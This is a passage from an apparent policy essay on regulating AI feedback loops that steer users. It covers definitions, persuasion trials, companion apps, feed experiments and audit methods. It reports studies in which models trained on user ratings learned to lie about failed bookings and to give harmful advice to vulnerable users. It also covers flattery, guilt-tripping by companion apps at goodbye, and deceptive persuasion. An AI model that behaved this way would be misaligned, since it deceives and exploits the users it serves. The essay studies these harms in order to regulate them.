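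In this definition, a person is "identifiable" if the system can direct its next action at the same person, even without knowing their name. The mattress chatbot's user is identifiable even in a single anonymous conversation, but people passing a shop window that changes with the average reaction of a crowd are not. A system "optimises" if its instructions, its training or the company's choice between versions favours behaviour that brings the target closer. The "target" is what the company measures and rewards, even if its advertising promises something else.

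| System | Target | Who set it | Covered by the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tutor that an adult signed up for | Fewer mistakes | User | No |
| Maths tutor that a school assigns | Better test results | School | Yes, wrongly |
| Quit-smoking app | No cigarettes | User | No |
| Sales agent told to close the sale | A purchase | Advertiser | Yes |
| Video feed scored on watch time | More minutes watched | Platform | Yes |
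| Music service that predicts the next song | The listener plays the song | Platform | Yes, probably wrongly |
| Companion with memory, tuned for daily returns | The user comes back tomorrow | Developer | Yes |
| Chatbot trained on many users' ratings | High ratings | Developer | Mostly not |
| Drowsiness warning in a car | An alert driver | Lawmakers and carmaker | Yes, wrongly |

Memory alone doesn't bring the companion within the definition. If its developer didn't train or select it to make people return, and it remembers a user's sister only so that the next conversation makes sense, it has no forbidden target. The budgeting coach, which all three of Rosenberg's wordings would ban, is lawful because its user chose the target.

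The school tutor and the drowsiness warning need exceptions. The law could let schools and parents set educational targets for children, and could exempt safety functions that other laws require. Both exceptions are easy to write, though companies would try to stretch the first, perhaps by calling a game educational because it includes some arithmetic.

The music service is a harder case because playing a song is conduct, and the listener didn't ask the service to maximise it. Read literally, the draft therefore covers almost every recommender, including the harmless ones that should count as ordinary personalisation.

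The law could exempt a system that is scored only on whether the person accepts the next item, provided the company doesn't train or select it on anything the person does later. This would exempt the one-round system in the example but not the ten-round system. It also wouldn't exempt a feed that is scored only on the next item if the company chose that feed using a monthly retention test. A sales agent wouldn't qualify either, because its score depends on a purchase several messages later. The exemption would cover systems that promote clickbait, but rules on misleading practices can deal with some of that.

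A path-specific test would be more exact. Courts would check whether the music service would score just as well if the listener's tastes had stayed the same. But they would have to decide in every case what the listener's original tastes were, whereas the simpler exemption depends on facts about how the company trained and tested its product.

The chatbot trained on ratings mostly falls outside the draft because the people who gave the ratings are not the people the next version talks to. The same applies to Meta's ad-writing model. Legislators could cover both by deleting the words "towards that person", but the law would then also cover an oven maker that redesigns a dial after complaints to satisfy its customers. It seems better to leave a pure outer loop to other rules. The draft would still cover an outer loop that tunes an inner one, as when a developer chooses between versions of a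 companion app by how many users return each day.

### Mixed goals

Most products have several objectives. A shop's chatbot may try to satisfy customers, sell mattresses and keep returns low. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns social robots, defines manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings to steer them in ways that primarily serve the system's or designer's objectives instead of the user's considered interests. "Primarily" is hard to apply when the objectives are measured in different units, such as sales in euros and customer satisfaction in star ratings.

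Consider a chatbot that rates each possible reply by

satisfaction + *λ* × chance of a sale,

where *λ* is the weight the company gives to selling. A shopper complains of a sore back. The chatbot could recommend a cheap topper for her old mattress, with an expected satisfaction of 0.8 and a 0.1 chance of selling a new one. Or it could recommend the new mattress, with a satisfaction of 0.6 and a 0.4 chance of a sale. It recommends the new mattress only if 0.6 + 0.4*λ* exceeds 0.8 + 0.1*λ*, which happens when *λ* is more than two-thirds.

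A court can therefore ask whether the chatbot would have given the same reply if *λ* had been zero, without deciding which goal is primary. In this example, the sales target doesn't change the shopper's advice when *λ* is 0.5, but it does when *λ* is 1. Lawyers already use this kind of "but for" question when they ask what caused an accident.

The test has two weaknesses. First, even a small *λ* will change some replies where the alternatives are nearly equal, so almost any commercial chatbot would fail over a million conversations unless the law tolerated some share of changed replies. Second, many chatbots have no *λ* to set to zero. The developer may have blended the goals during training, in which case the test would require a second model trained without the sales target.

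A system with a single, user-chosen target can also behave badly. The quit-smoking app would pass the draft's test even if it worked by humiliating people, much like the fitness coach. The draft defines control but not manipulation, so it can't replace rules against deception and abuse.

### Consent and changes of mind

The draft depends on users setting their own targets, but people change their minds. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. Both instructions came from Alice. If the assistant refuses, it pursues a target she no longer wants, but if it obeys, it fails to give the help she first asked for.

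Chin and colleagues count the ability to reset one's goals as part of being in control, which is a reason to follow the later instruction. A statute could therefore treat a target as the user's own only while the user can change or cancel it. But some people want help because they expect their resolve to weaken, so the law could let Alice choose in advance to delay any cancellation by a day.

The example becomes more troubling if the assistant's developer trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It might learn that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. She would end up eating badly, and the feedback loop would have led her to sincerely approve of the assistant.

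Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person a system should serve, and find problems with all of them. If the system goes by what the person wants at each moment, it can gain by making them easier to please. If it goes by what they want at the end, it ignores their earlier objections. If it follows their original wishes, it may hold them to views they would otherwise have outgrown. The most cautious of the eight permits influence only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system. In Bob's case, that rules out any action by the system.

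These results concern what an ideal system should do. A law only has to decide which targets a company may not impose, so it can use a less demanding test. It could require that the user chose the specific target before the loop began, and that nobody had used the same loop to obtain the choice. Alice's request for help with her diet would meet this test, but it would not be met if she had agreed to "a more relaxed approach" after the assistant had spent six months soothing her.

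Companies will also argue that users chose a target by using the product. Someone who opens a video app presumably wants entertainment, and the platform could say that it measures entertainment by minutes watched. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month. If a user answers ten hours and the system is still rewarded for keeping her watching for a twenty-fifth, more minutes is plainly not her target. They warn that platforms have a conflict of interest with some users over such preferences, so a platform should not be free to decide how to ask.

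### Loops nobody intended

Nobody at OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to flatter users, but it did, and simulations suggest that other systems could also develop behaviour their developers didn't intend. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard learning algorithm learned to shift simulated users' tastes through its recommendations. A definition that required a company to intend the target would miss such a system, but one that required no fault might punish a developer for something it could not have known.

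Krueger and colleagues offer useful terms for the middle ground. An incentive is *present* if changing users would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* if the way a company trains or selects the system would lead it to learn to raise the score this way, given enough capacity and experience. It is *pursued* if the system actually does so. In the ten-round example, the incentive is present all along, the monthly test reveals it, and a feed that shows sensational content pursues it.

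A law that banned incentives just for being present would cover nearly every product that people react to. If regulators first had to prove that a system had pursued such an incentive, they couldn't act until users had already changed. The draft's word "optimises" comes closest to the middle category, because it covers how a system is instructed, trained and selected. The advantage is that a company knows, or can find out, how it trains and selects its own products, even when it can't explain what a model has learned.

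Intent could then affect the penalty. A company that wrote "keep them talking" into a companion's instructions would face a fine from the start. A company that chose versions by how well they retained users, without realising what behaviour this favoured, might first be ordered to stop and be fined only if it continued. California's rule on dark patterns treats known effects in much the same way.

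### What would settle the question

A regulator could test a draft definition on real products, which would be more informative than arguing over examples that each side has chosen. It could collect the instructions, rewards and test criteria of a hundred products and give them to several panels of judges and engineers. Each panel would apply the definition without consulting the others. If the panels disagreed about many AI sales agents and feeds optimised for watch time, the definition would be too vague for an outright ban. If they agreed on those and disagreed only about a few unusual products, it would be no worse than the definitions in many existing laws. The trial would also show how many useful products the definition covers by mistake.

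A second experiment could test whether the law needs to mention targets at all. A large platform would run its usual feed for some users and a path-specific version for others, then compare the two groups' satisfaction after several months. Farquhar and colleagues found little loss of accuracy, but only in a simulation where they knew how tastes developed. If the result held for real users, lawmakers could require platforms to remove the control incentive from their feeds and avoid most disputes about who had set which target.

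It would also help to ask users. *Responsible Personalisation* notes that researchers still know little about where support becomes manipulation, or how people react when they recognise manipulation. Researchers could tell people what target a system had pursued with them and ask whether they would have agreed to it beforehand. If most users of the quit-smoking app said yes and most customers of the sales agent said no, the draft's distinction would match the judgement of the people it affects. If most of the customers didn't mind, a legislature would need another reason to protect them from a sales agent that had told them the truth.

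## How much do these loops change what people think and do?

A chatbot may persuade a shopper to buy a mattress by adapting to her skilfully, or simply by making good arguments. To measure the loop's effect, researchers have to switch the loop off for some people and keep everything else the same, but few have done this. Most trials compare a persuasive chatbot with no persuasion at all, so their results combine the effects of the facts it gave and any adapting it did.

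In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues predicted that a system's adjustments to its user would matter, because it can change its tactics after each reply and, over a long period, move someone in steps too small to notice. They had no measurements to support this. Researchers have since run large trials on opinions and smaller ones on purchases and dependence, but very few have lasted longer than a month.

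### Opinions move mostly with the number of facts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the opinion experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. In the first experiment, AI moved opinion about 13 points more than the control chat did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation.

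The AI's lead seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinion moved. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

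This counts against a ban on loops, because a leaflet can also contain 37 claims without responding to its reader. A rule about accuracy would address more of the problem. But every persuader in these experiments, human or machine, could respond to the other person, so the experiments can't show how much responding adds.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, varying one feature at a time.

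| Change to the chatbot | Extra movement in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Instructing it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Letting a second model choose each reply, with open models | 2.3 |
| Letting a second model choose each reply, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Giving it personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

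The conversations had a 41 to 52 per cent larger effect than the written message. Some of that difference must come from extra material, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and a 200-word message takes about one minute to read.

Personal data added the least, no more than one point whether the researchers put it in the instructions, trained models on it or used it to select replies. This is good evidence that a stored file on someone's age, party and initial views does little for political persuasion. It is weaker evidence about the effect of what a chatbot learns during a conversation, because the chatbots without a file could still read everything the participant typed.

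The closest thing to a control loop in these experiments was using a second model to choose each reply, because the system used the participant's reactions to adjust its replies towards a target. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies. A scoring model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted how far each one would shift the participant's opinion given the conversation so far, and the system sent the reply with the largest predicted shift.

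A rough calculation suggests that extra facts explain only part of the gain. With open models, this method added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation. In the same experiments, each additional claim went with about 0.30 points of persuasion, so the extra claims would account for

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

out of 2.32. The rest may come from fitting the argument to the person. It may equally come from picking arguments that work better on everybody, which a company could do without sensing anything. A scoring model that ignored the participant's replies would have separated the two explanations, but the experiments did not include one.

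Other researchers have found much larger effects from personalisation. In a debate experiment with 900 people, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 personal information about its opponents. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports the result as 81.2 per cent higher odds of persuasion than for human debaters without such information. Because the debaters differed as well as the information they had, we can't tell how much the information contributed. The 2026 paper also cites four studies of 1,788 people in which messages that ChatGPT had personalised were more persuasive than generic ones. Those studies isolate the effect of personalisation, but they tested only single messages, which can't adapt to a reader's responses.

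Part of the conflict is over what "tailoring" means. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that it may mean signalling that a message is meant for the reader, telling readers something about themselves, or choosing content that addresses whatever drives their behaviour. Only the last resembles the mattress chatbot's search for the right objection, and demographic data is a poor basis for choosing such content.

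### Signatures and sales follow other rules

The finding about facts does not extend to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation.

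In the second experiment, the chatbot that argued with information about the issue changed opinions most but increased signatures least, by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from a chatbot that could choose among all the techniques during the conversation.

That last comparison is one of the few large tests of adaptive tactics against fixed ones, and the adaptive tactics did better by 2.5 points. Even this small margin may overstate the effect of adapting, since the flexible chatbot also had more techniques to use. All the chatbots could respond to what participants wrote, so the result is about the choice of tactics, not responsiveness in general.

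The most striking figures come from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, hardly more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did, a difference that could easily be luck. When the researchers told the same chatbot to steer people towards sponsored books, 61.2 per cent chose one.

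The two chatbot versions had the same catalogue and interface but differed in whose goal the model served, which is the criterion in Chollet's test. I think this is the best evidence so far for regulating targets that a sponsor sets. It is weaker evidence for banning the loop, because a chatbot that gave everyone the same enthusiastic description of each sponsored book might have sold nearly as many.

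The experiment also gives little support for relying on labels. When participants saw a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5 per cent still chose one, and the drop from 61.2 per cent was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions lowered that share to 40.7 per cent, but participants then correctly identified the promoted books less than a tenth of the time.

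The stakes were small. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and most did, at similar rates in every group. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points among those the chatbot had tried to persuade. People may resist persuasion more when they are spending €800 on a mattress.

### A chatbot that reads the pulse

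Rosenberg worries most about a system that reads a user's bodily signals as well as their words. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) directly tested such a system. Each of 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and held four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received the participant's heart rate and pupil size after each turn, with instructions to infer their state, choose a tone and never mention the signals. During the first two conversations, participants did not know that the chatbot might be reading their bodily signals.

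While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot with sensing 1.42 points more persuasive than the one without, on a seven-point scale. After the researchers told them about the sensing, the gap shrank to 0.33 points. Over all the conversations, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it used sensing, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 1.07. They moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. This effect on opinions did not clearly change after participants learned about the sensing, though 24 people are too few to rule out a change.

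The experiment supports Rosenberg's prediction, but it doesn't yet show that reading the pulse makes a chatbot more persuasive. Switching the sensing off removed both the body signals and the instructions to infer the user's state and adapt to it. The sensing chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, which may be more persuasive regardless of the user's pulse. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly every reply when the model had both signals and instructions, in 15 per cent of replies with the instructions alone, and in 3 per cent with the signals alone. The test didn't show whether the adapted replies suited the person.

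An inexpensive follow-up study could give the chatbot heartbeat data from someone other than the user. If the chatbot were just as persuasive, its advantage would come from how it communicates, and banning the sensor would achieve little.

### Training on what users reward

For the outer loop, the strongest evidence from real users comes from Chai, a companion app. Irvine and colleagues (2023) trained a scoring model on signs of engagement, such as whether a user kept chatting. Chai's chatbot then wrote several replies and sent the highest-scoring one. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this method lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent and raised retention by more than 30 per cent.

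The Chai experiment does isolate the effect of the company's feedback, which was several times the gain in clicks from Meta's ad-writing model. But conversations may have grown longer because a dull chatbot became more entertaining. The experiment did not measure whether users slept less, saw fewer friends or wished they had stopped sooner, so it shows that an outer loop can change behaviour but not that it harms anyone.

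The GPT-4o update of April 2025 has the opposite weakness. People agree that its flattery was bad, but nobody knows how much it changed what users thought or did. OpenAI's account gives no figure for how many users made a rash decision or came to hold a false belief while the update was live. The company admitted that its checks before release didn't include a test for flattery. It also reported that stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they generally did.

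*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later experiments which suggest that flattery has effects beyond the chat. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict with someone else. Ibrahim and colleagues found that longer exposure affected how satisfied people were with their social lives. These findings concern what the chatbot says, so they would also apply to a chatbot that a developer deliberately wrote to flatter. The loop matters because it can make a chatbot flattering when nobody intended it.

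In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) watched this happen in a simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model that behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the first model on those ratings, collected new conversations and ratings, and repeated the cycle.

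Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement and to tell customers that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began, more subtly, to talk customers out of the trip so that they would not discover the error.

The most important result for lawmakers came from a version in which only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to identify those users from clues in the conversation and gave them harmful advice, while treating everyone else properly. This weakens the case for excluding chatbots trained on many users' ratings from the draft definition, because such training can still produce a model that targets vulnerable individuals.

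All of these users were simulated, and the researchers decided which ones would reward bad advice. The experiment shows what training does if some real users also reward bad advice, but it is unknown how many do.

Newer work has found similar effects. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained with a reward based only on the change in a listener's belief. In one setting, the model played a prosecutor trying to convince a juror that a defendant was guilty. Training increased the use of false information, misrepresentation and pressure, particularly when the juror initially thought guilt unlikely. In the experiments on British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that selecting replies for persuasion made the open models' claims slightly less accurate, by 2.2 percentage points. Both results support regulating the reward as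 well as the tactics it produces.

### Companions, goodbyes and loneliness

Real companion apps behave much like the invented bot that claimed to feel abandoned. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with six popular companion apps and then said goodbye. In 37 per cent of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret they would miss.

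In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect, which counts against the argument that people stay because they like the product. The increase may be less dramatic than it sounds, since most people presumably write very little after an ordinary goodbye.

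A programmer could produce this tactic with a fixed script that watches for the word "bye". So the evidence supports banning the specific design, as Washington's bill would do for feigned loneliness, at least as well as it supports banning loops. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app. A company might keep them if it tuned its bot on minutes per evening, but might drop them if it tuned on subscriptions after a year.

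It is harder to establish whether companions make people lonely. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to different kinds of conversation. They registered their questions in advance and paid each participant $100, according to OpenAI's accompanying report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

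People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for where they started on each measure. But participants chose how long to chat, so the chatting may not have caused the loneliness. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, far below the four hours in the invented case. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one.

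In the study's random comparison, people given the expressive voice talked longest, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text users. They appeared less dependent than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent, but that adjustment is questionable because the voice itself changed the time spent. If a design causes dependence by keeping people talking, adjusting for time hides that effect.

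In the most informative recent trial, which tested the effect of memory, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a memory of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a questionnaire, and the third's had neither. Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went on. Neither kind of personalisation measurably changed this, or led people to accept impossible suggestions more often.

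The groups also differed in smaller ways. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster when their chatbot had a memory, and they accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but these were exploratory findings among many comparisons. After five days, participants with either the memory chatbot or the impersonal one felt less comfortable asking other people for advice, so a chatbot can affect someone's relationships without having a memory. Participants whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not become less comfortable.

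These results fit the distinction between personalisation and control. The chatbots used memory to give advice, and nobody had tuned them to bring people back. A ban on memory by itself looks hard to justify on this evidence, at least for adults. The trial didn't test a companion that uses memory to find out what keeps a lonely man talking, so it doesn't show that such a companion is harmless.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe a longer trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), who varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. The chatbot's aim again mattered more than its memory. Relationship-seeking had some effect on attachment, while access to past conversations had no effect on emotional or social health, though it did make people see the chatbot more as a friend than as a tool.

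### Feeds with the ranking switched off

Social media allows a cleaner experiment, because a platform can replace its ranked feed with a chronological one. Guess and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta for tens of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users, for three months around the 2020 American election. On Facebook, people with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time than the average American user, compared with 37 per cent more for people with the chronological feed, so removing the ranking cut time on Facebook by about a fifth. The change made no detectable difference to polarisation or political attitudes.

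In a later experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and moved some political views to the right. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. If that is typical, the experiment on Meta's platforms may have missed effects that the ranking had before the experiment began, and banning a loop would not undo its earlier effects.

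Neither experiment separates the effect of the feedback from the effect of the content it favours. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed only the content. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, they re-ranked the X feeds of about 1,250 volunteers to show more or fewer posts expressing hostility to political opponents. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Their tool rated posts by content and did not use the reader's reactions, so a company could produce the same effect without a loop.

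The best evidence that the time people spend on apps doesn't simply reflect what they want comes from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who studied about 2,000 Android users. Participants who could set limits on their own future use cut their time on social media and similar apps by about 16 per cent over 12 weeks. In the economists' model, self-control problems accounted for 31 per cent of social media use. That figure depends on the model, and it covers everything that makes an app hard to put down, including friends, notifications and boredom as well as adaptive ranking. How much each contributes is an open question.

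### Months and minorities

The effects of a single conversation mostly fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in opinion remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A company that wanted a lasting change would have to keep repeating the conversations.

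A loop does exactly that. Suppose that each monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points, and 40 per cent of any accumulated change survives to the next month. If every repeat worked as well as the first, the total just after each conversation would level off at

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

People may grow bored or suspicious, which would lower the total effect, or trust the chatbot more, which would raise it. Few studies have measured people repeatedly, so *Talk2AI* (2026) collected conversations in which people discussed the same topic with the same model every week for four weeks. That is still short compared with the six months in the companion case.

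Averages may also hide harm to a few people. If a loop raised dependence by one point on a five-point scale, but only for the 2 per cent of users it had learned to target, the average would rise by 0.02 points. No trial described here could detect that. The Google DeepMind trial, for example, was designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations.

*How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the think tank CFG, similarly argues that social media studies of "screen time" find a weak average effect because they group vulnerable users with resilient ones, and that only platforms hold the individual records needed to separate them. This criticism is fair, but a harmless product would also show a weak average effect, so the criticism is a reason to demand the records without assuming what they contain.

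### An experiment that would settle it

The evidence lacks a comparison between a chatbot that adapts and one that delivers the same material without adapting. Psychologists make this kind of comparison with a yoked control, in which one participant receives the sequence of events that another participant's behaviour produced.

Researchers could test a sales chatbot on three groups of shoppers who are spending their own money. In the adaptive group, the chatbot would choose each sales argument based on the shopper's reactions. In the copied group, each shopper would get the same arguments, in the same order, as someone in the adaptive group, and the chatbot would still answer factual questions. In the neutral group, the chatbot would answer questions without trying to sell anything. The difference between the adaptive and copied groups would measure the effect of the loop, and the difference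 between the copied and neutral groups would measure the effect of the sales pitch.

The neutral group would still be influenced. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a language model shifted opinions even when the model had no instruction to persuade. But comparison with this group would still show what the sponsor's target added.

If a fifth of the copied group bought a mattress, the researchers would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 22 per cent. If they found no difference, rules on truthfulness and sponsorship would deal with nearly everything that matters. In the invented mattress example, adaptation raised sales from 20 to 30 per cent. A result like that would mean a third of the chatbot's sales depended on the loop, and no rule about individual messages could address those sales. Nothing in the opinion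 trials suggests an effect that large, but they measured opinions rather than purchases.

To measure slow harms that a sales experiment would miss, a companion company could run a holdout test, giving some new users a version that nobody had trained or selected to increase return visits. After six months, researchers would compare the groups on loneliness, sleep, and the gap between the time people spent using the companion and the time they had wanted to spend. They would also count severe cases in each group instead of relying on averages. To detect a rise in severe dependence from 1 to 2 per cent of users, they would need about 2,300 people per group to finish the study, whereas Chai's engagement tests used groups of 10,000.

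## What technical audits could verify

Chai could measure what its training did to users because it ran the app and kept the logs. An outside auditor has much less access and data. To prove that a company runs a forbidden control loop, she has to show that its system senses a person's reactions, uses them to choose what it does next, and works towards a target that somebody other than the user set. She can often show sensing and adjustment using ordinary user accounts. The target is harder to prove, because a helpful chatbot and a manipulative one both respond to a worried customer, and the evidence that distinguishes them is mostly in the company's files.

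### Accounts that differ only in their reactions

The simplest audit uses pairs of new accounts. The auditor gives both accounts in a pair the same age, location and type of phone, then lingers on diet videos in one and scrolls past them in the other. If the feeds diverge, the difference in behaviour is the likely cause. Feeds also vary by chance, so the auditor needs many pairs, including some in which both accounts are used identically, to measure that variation.

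The Wall Street Journal ran a similar test in 2021 with more than 100 automated TikTok accounts, which showed interest only by pausing on a video or watching it again. One account lingered on sad videos. After about 36 minutes of viewing, 93 per cent of what TikTok showed it was about sadness or depression. This was good evidence that TikTok sensed the account's behaviour and adjusted to it, but weaker evidence that it had a target, because a service designed only to show people what they like might have done the same. The test also couldn't measure the effect on a person, because an automated account can't become sadder or decide that it has seen enough.

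Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, turn such comparisons into a formal test:

1. The auditor writes the rule as a comparison, for example that an anxious shopper should see much the same offers as a calm one.
2. She invents pairs of users who differ only in that respect and runs the platform's algorithm on both.
3. She estimates what each feed would lead the "most gullible user" to believe, meaning someone who takes every item at face value.
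4. She fails the platform if the two sets of beliefs are further apart than chance would explain.

If the most gullible user would make the same decisions after seeing either of two feeds, other users should too. The auditor has to be able to run the algorithm on made-up users, but she doesn't need to see how it works or look at anyone's personal data.

In the simplest case, each item has a score for how hard it pushes a purchase, and the gullible user believes the average. Suppose each feed has *m* items and the scores have a standard deviation of *σ*. The platform fails if the two averages differ by at least

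*σ* × √(2*c*/*m*),

where *c* depends on how many false alarms the auditor will accept. For a 5 per cent rate, *c* is 3.84. With 100 items and a standard deviation of 2 points, the limit is about 0.55 points. A feed that pushes anxious shoppers a whole point harder would fail.

The 5 per cent false-positive rate applies to each pair, so an auditor who tests 100 pairs should expect a compliant platform to fail about five times. The auditor can allow for this by setting a maximum share of failures.

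Under the formula, a company could also pass without treating anxious shoppers any better. If it adds more varied items until the standard deviation reaches 4 points, the limit rises to 1.1, and the feed that pushed one point harder now passes. Cen and Shah welcome this effect because it rewards platforms for showing people a wider range of content, but it is a loophole in a test for steering.

The rule must also name the user reactions that shouldn't affect how the system behaves, because some should. A language tutor, for example, has to treat a pupil who makes mistakes differently from one who doesn't. If an auditor can't find a natural match for a user, they can compare the user's feed with a reference feed instead. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) develops this approach alongside a test on pairs of users.

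Real users can help by donating their data. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and some researchers ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records what a site recommends. Mozilla used such an extension in 2022 with nearly 23,000 YouTube users to test whether the site's feedback buttons worked. The most effective, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, while the dislike button prevented only 12 per cent. These results bear more directly on who sets the target, because a feed that keeps showing what its user has rejected is probably optimised for something else, though it may just be bad at using feedback. However, volunteers are rarely typical users, and their records don't include items the system evaluated but didn't show.

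### Scripted conversations

To test the mattress chatbot, an auditor could write two scripts that are identical until the third message, when one shopper accepts the price and the other hesitates. A language model's replies vary, so she would run each script many times. If the chatbot invented a deadline in 30 per cent of the hesitant conversations and 10 per cent of the others, about 64 conversations of each kind would give her an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

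An auditor can learn more by scripting a shopper whose interests conflict with the seller's. The shopper might describe a sore back that a cheap mattress topper would relieve, or mention that she is already in debt. If the chatbot meets every objection with a new argument for an €800 mattress, it probably has a sales target, though it may have picked up pushy language from its training data without anyone rewarding it for sales.

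Scripts can also include loneliness or distress, as in the farewell experiment on six companion apps. But the auditor has to guess which users to imitate. Williams and colleagues' simulated model gave harmful advice only to the 2 per cent of users who rewarded it. An auditor who drew test users at random from that population would need 149 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such user. If she invented the test users instead, she might never think of this type.

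Harm that emerges only over time is even harder to test for with a script. Roeingh asks how the provider of an AI companion can do it. An auditor could simulate six months of evening conversations in a few days, but a script can't grow dependent on the bot. The test can show that the bot starts to object when the user leaves, but not that anybody stays home because of those objections.

Standard test suites make results comparable between companies. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, sent 660 prompts to 14 language models. They designed the prompts to provoke six kinds of behaviour:

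- favouring the developer's own products
- fostering a false friendship that keeps the user coming back
- flattering the user's existing opinions
- pretending to be a person
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

Three language models then classified each of the 9,240 replies and found the behaviour in 48 per cent of them on average. False friendship ranged from 41 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 per cent for Llama 3 70B, while flattery averaged only 13 per cent. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, but the differences between developers suggest that such behaviour depends partly on choices they can change.

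The prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the 48 per cent is not the rate in everyday use. More importantly, the researchers collected only one reply to each prompt, which can't reveal a control loop because the system needs a reaction before it can adjust. Kran and colleagues also couldn't systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, where a sponsored agent's sales target is likely to be. One of the three judges, a Gemini model, detected less favouritism in Gemini models than the other two did, which is a reason not to let companies grade themselves.

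### Tracing signals and memories

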